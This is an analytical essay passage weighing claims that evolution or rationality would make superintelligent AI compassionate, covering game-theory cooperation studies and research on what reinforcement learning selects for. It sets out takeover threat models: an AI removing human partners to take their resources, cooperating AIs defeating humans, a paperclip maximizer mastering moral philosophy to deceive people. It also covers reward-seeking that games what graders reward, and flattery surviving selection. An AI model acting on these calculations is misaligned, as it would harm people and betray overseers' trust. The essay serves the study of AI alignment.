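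Tyler, who wanted to test for universal values by rerunning evolution, defended them differently. He answered the objection that morality isn't in the laws of physics by saying that convection and the branching patterns of rivers aren't either, yet both turn up everywhere.

When Yudkowsky asked why such a fact should affect what anyone ought to do, Tyler answered that if there is a universal moral attractor, then either our civilization is heading there, or others that are will destroy or absorb us. He said our own morals might turn out to be an "early negative moral mutation". That danger would be worth knowing about, but it isn't a reason to share the values of the civilizations that pose it. Yudkowsky replied that what Tyler meant by morality obviously had nothing to do with what Yudkowsky himself tried to work out when deciding what he should do.

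Pernar said that evolution had everything to do with ethics. He quoted Valentin Turchin's argument that evolution erases ethical teachings that run against it "from the memory of the world". But a teaching can be right even if it does not survive. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands had a law against killing, and in 1835 invaders from New Zealand killed or enslaved most of them. It is hard to see how the invasion could have made the law wrong, even though it was dangerous to keep.

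Agreement can be evidence of truth when people reach it independently, as when several mathematicians arrive at the same result. In Tyler's scenario, however, minds come to agree partly because those that disagree are destroyed or absorbed.

### The case from moral realism

The best case for convergence today starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and does not rely on selection or counterfeit utility. An AI able to take over the world would presumably have to know a lot of mathematics and many truths about what is possible and impossible, and nobody discovers these by observation. An AI that can find such truths should also be able to discover that happiness, unlike paperclips, is worth pursuing.

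The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has made a related argument. In the usual story, the paperclip maximizer masters human moral philosophy in order to deceive people, but never uses it to question its own directive. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial. Modern training methods strengthen his point, because they shape an AI's behaviour without writing a utility function into it, so the AI may have no fixed directive to protect.

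This still doesn't explain how an AI would get from knowing to wanting. For that step, defenders of convergence use a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. A man cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. This seems irrational, and a fully rational person would presumably stop having this preference. If so, a fully rational AI might stop wanting to make paperclips, and might come to see the difference between its own suffering and other people's as no less arbitrary than the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday.

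But Parfit specified that the man has no false beliefs. He knows how much the operation will hurt, that it will happen to him, and that the names of the days are a convention. More intelligence wouldn't give him anything he lacks. We can still call him irrational, but then being rational includes wanting the right things, and an AI could be very intelligent without being rational in that sense.

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to Parfit's realism, draws the same conclusion. He compares possible sets of beliefs to a giant spider web with many centres, each a coherent view of the world. Reasoning moves a mind from its starting point toward a nearby centre, and nothing visibly marks the true one. Defenders of convergence answer that we can also grasp new truths directly through reasoning, as we seem to when we see that something is impossible. Chappell replies that false beliefs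 about what is possible may turn out to be incoherent, but false moral beliefs don't seem to be. This seems right, since a paperclip maximizer need not contradict itself.

Other people who believe in objective morality also reject convergence. Bryan Caplan, an economist who has defended moral realism, responded on Econlib to Yudkowsky's list of claims and agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

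Chappell's view leaves room for modest optimism. An AI that learns from an enormous amount of human writing starts with beliefs and values close to ours, and further reasoning might well lead it to a morality we would recognize. But that result would depend on its starting point, and an equally rational AI that started elsewhere could end up with different values.

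## Whether selection would make AI compassionate

Pernar also made an argument that does not require a rational mind to recognize anything. In 2009 he called compassion one of the conditions of our existence and predicted that anyone who ignored it would be less likely to survive, "particularly in the very long run". If the same is true of AIs, the uncompassionate ones will eventually die out, whatever they believe, and the compassionate ones will remain. This is an empirical claim, and he later collected evidence for it.

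### Bostrom's warning and Pernar's reply

Pernar argued mainly against Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the paper Bostrom had announced on SL4. Bostrom criticized what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will continue in a good direction because it has produced ever more advanced creatures so far. He thought the past record was weak evidence because observers exist only where life survived long enough to produce them. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, observers on the remaining planets would see a long history of success.

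Even a reliable trend might not continue. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people copy their minds onto computers and find it cheaper to hire specialized software than to think for themselves. They rent modules for arithmetic, for language, and eventually for managing their lives. Those who prefer to do their own thinking lose out to more efficient competitors. The result could be a very productive society with nobody conscious in it. In another scenario, the workers are still conscious but do only dull work, because love, jokes and games no longer help anyone compete.

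Bostrom claimed only that we have no strong reason to rule out either outcome. If they are the default, he thought the only remedy was a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top. It could tax outsourcing and subsidize the kinds of life we value. A smaller power that tried this would fall behind its rivals.

In *The future of human evolution revisited 2.0*, Pernar (2013) answered that "nothing could be further from the truth". He listed evidence from chemistry, biology, game theory and history that cooperation wins, and concluded that selfishness is a "harbinger of death". Some of this evidence is less reassuring than he thought. For example, the summary he quoted of Steven Pinker's book on the decline of violence includes Pinker's warning that the decline is "not guaranteed to continue". Bostrom had said much the same about progress in general.

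A bigger problem with the reply is that Bostrom's scenario also fits the evidence that cooperators beat loners, since his modules share standards, trade services and fit together more closely than any group of people. Pernar needs evidence that selection favours caring about others, which his studies mostly do not measure.

### What the cooperation studies found

The simplest example on Pernar's list is an RNA experiment that Vaidya, Manapat and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2012 as *Spontaneous network formation among cooperative RNA replicators*. They used RNA fragments that can join into working molecules. Some of these molecules helped assemble more of their own kind, while others formed a ring of three in which each helped assemble the next. When the two sorts competed in the same mixture, the ring grew faster.

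In National Geographic's *A network of molecules, building each other at the dawn of life*, the biochemist Nick Lane called the result interesting but "probably too clean and tidy" for a realistic early Earth, where such networks would have needed help from minerals and other chemicals. The result is also far from the compassion Pernar predicts, since a molecule in the ring helps its neighbour only because of its shape. What selection favours depends on the set-up. In Sol Spiegelman's experiments on RNA evolution, "the fittest simply meant the fastest replicating", the biologist Eugene Koonin told Quanta Magazine (2022).

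Pernar also cited research on parasites that pass from parent to child. These tend to become milder, because a parasite that stops its host from having children cannot spread to the next generation. But a parasite that spreads between strangers does not depend on its host's children, and an AI that can build its successors without human help is in a similar position.

His evidence about intelligence came from a press summary of a simulation, which reported that intelligence increased as cooperation did. In the simulation, described in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012), populations of 50 small neural networks played one of two games repeatedly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the Snowdrift game, cooperating is worthwhile even if the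 other player defects, just as a driver stuck behind a snowdrift would do better to clear it alone than to stay stuck. Networks that earned more had more offspring, and mutations added or removed neurons. McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by the number of neurons, each of which slightly reduced a network's fitness. They ran each game ten times for 50,000 generations.

Selection for intelligence was strongest when cooperation was rising above the level expected in a single round, so the press summary had some basis. But Pernar's argument depends on the reverse effect, that intelligence increases cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, more intelligent populations cooperated less on average, with a rank correlation of −0.23. In Snowdrift they cooperated more, but the correlation was only 0.009. They also reached greater extremes of both cooperation and defection. Some networks evolved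 to cooperate at first and then switch to defection, and McNally and colleagues described the contest as a Machiavellian arms race.

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described "zero-determinant" strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which let a player fix an opponent's average score or demand an unfair share. In the study Pernar liked best, *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) asked whether such strategies would last. A player earns 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 when both cooperate, 1 when both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. They matched a coercive strategy, which holds every opponent to an average score of 2, against Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

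| Average earnings per round | Against a coercive player | Against Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive player | 2 | 2.45 |
| Pavlov | 2 | 3 |

The coercive player beats Pavlov in every match. But coercive players also hold each other to 2 points, while Pavlov players earn 3 together, so Pavlov does better in any mixed population. In simulations with 1,024 players, Pavlov took over.

This supports Pernar up to a point, and he quoted Adami's comment that "evolution will punish you if you're selfish and mean". He thought the study could have led to an a priori argument for spiritual "oneness". But a player that always defects, which is a cruder kind of selfishness, also drives out the coercive strategy, earning 2 from it and conceding only 0.75. When Adami and Hintze allowed mutations, the coercive strategy evolved into either a cooperating or a defecting one, depending on the mutation rate.

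Adami and Hintze also gave the coercive players a way to recognize each other, so that they could cooperate among themselves and exploit everyone else. Once these players make up more than 20% of the population, they drive out unconditional defectors. Against defectors that can also recognize their own kind, they need more than 69%. Adami and Hintze expected this advantage to be brief, because the victims would evolve to fake the signal or learn to see through it. AIs that could inspect each other's code would have the same advantage over people, and it could last longer because people evolve slowly.

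Later results are mixed. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, found that extortion is temporary in large populations but helps move selfish players toward compliance, which other strategies can then undermine. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had people play against extortionate or generous opponents. The extortioners beat every human they played but earned less than the generous players, because people gave up some of their own winnings to punish them. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that extortioners earned more than generous players when the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, presumably because people see less point in punishing a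 machine. Pulcu (2024), in *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness*, adds that individualistic play may drive cooperative humans to extinction even though it is bad for fitness.

### When one player can remove the other

In all these games, a player who annoys a partner has to go on living with that partner or with others like it. Suppose you are playing for Adami and Hintze's payoffs against someone who never forgives, and who will defect forever if you defect once. After each round, the game continues with probability *δ*. If you always cooperate, you expect to earn 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. If you defect, you get 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

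3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2. At *δ* = 0.9, for example, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14.

Now suppose you can remove your partner, take their resources and get 4 in every round. For any value of *δ*, your total of 4/(1 − *δ*) is more than the 3/(1 − *δ*) you would get by cooperating.

Removing a partner may lose a player points, but it is still worthwhile if the loss is less than 1/(1 − *δ*), which is 2 points at *δ* = 0.5 and 100 points at *δ* = 0.99. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) is subtitled "How caring about the future promotes cooperation across scales", and caring about the future does promote cooperation in the first version of the game. But in the second version, a patient player has more to gain from removing its partner, because it will enjoy the extra point for longer.

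The choice of 4 matters because the stronger player would want to keep its partner if the figure were below 3. People would be safe from a self-interested superintelligence if they were worth more to it as partners than their land, energy and materials would be worth without them. The cooperation studies don't show whether this would be the case, because none of them let a player get rid of its partner and take its resources.

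### How many AIs, and whom they need

Kaj Sotala, who debated Pernar on LiveJournal, thought the argument worked only in a soft takeoff, a slow rise to superintelligence with many AIs interacting. In a hard takeoff, where one or a few AIs take control quickly, he wrote, "we simply get a paperclip maximizer". Pernar corrected a LessWrong commenter who attributed these words to him, and referred readers to the LiveJournal discussion for his own clarifications. He continued to apply his claim to any AI above the human level.

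A soft takeoff might not help people either. Robin, the commenter who had questioned Pernar's premises, accepted that a community of AIs might develop altruism among its members, but argued that the AIs would have no need to extend it to humans if humans never seriously got in their way. Pernar's goal of co-existence does cover humans, but he derived it from Kant, not from selection. Another commenter doubted that the AIs would tolerate each other, since a self-improving AI might eventually be able to do for itself anything a rival could do for it.

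Others suggested that a single dominant power could end evolution. Pernar called this "the typical Bostromian reply" and said nobody can ignore a force of nature forever. Someone answered that gravity is a force of nature too, and that we should reach escape velocity. Pernar compared resisting selection to hovering a space shuttle at an altitude of 10 km, which works until the fuel runs out.

The comparison assumes that resisting selection uses up something the AI cannot replace. Bostrom thought that error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes negligible, but that unwanted variants might still arise through learning and growth, so a singleton AI would have to keep policing itself. That would use resources every year, but with no rival to exploit this, the singleton could continue for as long as it had new resources coming in. Pernar's best answer would be that a rival might eventually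 arrive from another civilization. Until then, the singleton could keep whatever goal it started with.

### Compassion within groups

As evidence that compassion is more than a local accident, Pernar cited its central place in the teachings of Zoroaster, the Buddha, Lao Zi and Jesus, who lived far apart. A commenter objected that compassion had evolved only once, in mammals. Pernar replied that we know of only one species with human-level rationality, so this evidence was "as good as it gets". Robin suggested looking at dogs, wolves and perhaps birds, which seem to have something like morality. Pernar at first dismissed this as bordering on "random", though Robin was trying to help him. Similar behaviour in separate lineages would be much better evidence than four teachers from the same species, although it would still come from social animals living among rough equals.

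He also quoted a passage in which Darwin argued that a tribe with many brave, loyal and sympathetic members would be "victorious over other tribes". This is a good explanation of kindness within a tribe, but the kind tribe succeeds by defeating other tribes. AIs that cooperate with one another might defeat humans in the same way.

Darwin was describing group selection, in which competition between groups favours a trait that may harm the individuals who have it. Pernar relied on a modern version, the biologist David Sloan Wilson's theory of multilevel selection. Yudkowsky (2007) explained in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* why most biologists had become wary of such arguments. Some had once expected animals to limit their own breeding for the good of the group, although individuals that bred freely would leave more descendants. When experimenters repeatedly bred flour beetles from the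 groups with the smallest populations, the beetles ate each other's eggs and larvae instead of limiting their own breeding.

Yudkowsky raised a related objection in the comments on Steve Jurvetson's blog entry *Can friendly AI evolve?*, where Jurvetson, an investor, posted it for him. Yudkowsky wrote that evolving a Friendly AI "looks impossible". Selection for fitness did not give humans a desire for fitness, and breeding AIs for kind behaviour would likewise give them whatever drives had produced that behaviour during the breeding. Those drives might produce different behaviour later. So selection might not produce compassionate minds, even if Pernar is right that it rewards compassionate acts.

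Jurvetson added that a perfectly selfless creature would consume nothing and soon die. The breeder therefore has to reward survival as well, which may bring back the survival instinct the breeder was trying to avoid.

### Hall, Fox and Cannon

Hall used some of the same theory as Pernar in 2007, but he was more careful about its conditions. He relied on Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, where players that cooperated with other cooperators did well. AIs might cooperate better than people, because they could keep track of more partners and prove their honesty by opening their code to inspection. They might also live long enough to face the consequences of any crime. But Hall admitted that AIs could differ in ability much more than humans do, which might cancel the pressure to return favours. He also wanted builders to give the first AIs a conscience, because he thought they would be superhuman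 psychopaths without one. That view is closer to Pernar's early paper than to the 2009 claim.

Hall thought humans would still be useful to much more capable AIs because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that two producers can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make one of either. Over an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys. You give him twelve widgets for all eight doohickeys, which saves you half an hour of work and saves Joe four hours.

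The arithmetic is correct, but it compares trading with Joe only to leaving him alone. An AI might also be able to put a copy of itself at Joe's workbench. That would give it another eight hours of its own work every day, compared with the half hour it saves by trading.

Joshua Fox, who had discussed compassion and respect on SL4, gave a talk in 2010 arguing that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) summarizes the talk and replies to it. Fox distinguished instrumental benevolence, which depends on others being able to watch, reward and punish the agent, from axiomatic benevolence, in which kindness is one of the agent's basic goals. He argued that people may be unable to reward or punish a superintelligence, and used horses as an example of how limited instrumental benevolence can be. He also argued that most possible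 goals do not include human welfare.

Cannon answered that the animal rights movement is growing. This is a fair point about people, but horses did not bring the movement about by rewarding or punishing them. It drew on sympathy that people already had, so it doesn't show how an AI without sympathy would acquire it. Cannon also asked whether an AI that destroyed the conditions for pursuing its own goal would really be superintelligent. An AI that wants to win at chess might spare its opponents for this reason, but an AI can make paperclips without people. Like Pernar, Cannon doubted that an AI could last if it did not respond to the pressures that had made humans kinder. But he completely agreed with Fox that builders should engineer benevolence into an AI rather than wait for it to appear.

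### What AI training selects for

Developers already put AIs through a kind of selection. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever tendencies led to high rewards. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* treats this and natural selection as similar feedback loops, described by similar equations. The important difference for Pernar's argument is that in reinforcement learning, people choose the rewards.

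They do not choose everything that the rewards strengthen. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks traits that spread without being a target, using an equation that George Price devised for genetics. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*,

where *z* is the trait, *w* is fitness or reward, and *w̄* is the average reward. Suppose half of a model's answers are warm, and that warm answers earn 0.6 on average while cold ones earn 0.4. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the share of warm answers rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. This happens even if the warm answers scored higher only because they were also more accurate. Compassion could spread in this way, but so could indifference, if the indifferent answers happened to be the accurate ones.

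*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favours reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to get a high reward, over habits that earn high rewards without that reasoning. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety can make it dominate even if it was rare at the start. As a rough example, suppose an AI makes 1,000 attempts spread evenly over ten kinds of task. It can practise a habit suited to one kind 100 times. With 1,000 kinds of task, it can practise each specialized habit only once, but it can still practise working out what the grader rewards on every attempt.

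Compassion is also a general strategy, and it might spread just as well if graders rewarded it everywhere. But a reward-seeker would be kind to people only as long as kindness improved its score, which is Fox's instrumental benevolence.

A model's starting point also matters. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training amplifies tendencies that are already strong. This somewhat supports Hall's suggestion that AIs should start out nice, since a model that is considerate before reinforcement learning may become more so, provided its considerate answers receive high rewards.

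Selection continues after training, because people keep using some models and drop others. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an AI's copies as a population whose growth depends on how often humans reward one kind of action over another. All the copies face the same conditions at once, so if they all take an action that goes unrewarded, the population dies out. In the simplest case, where only the rewarded copies continue, a population grows fastest if the share of copies taking an action equals the probability that humans reward it. For example, if people reward honesty over flattery 70% of the time, selection favours a population in which 30% of the copies flatter.
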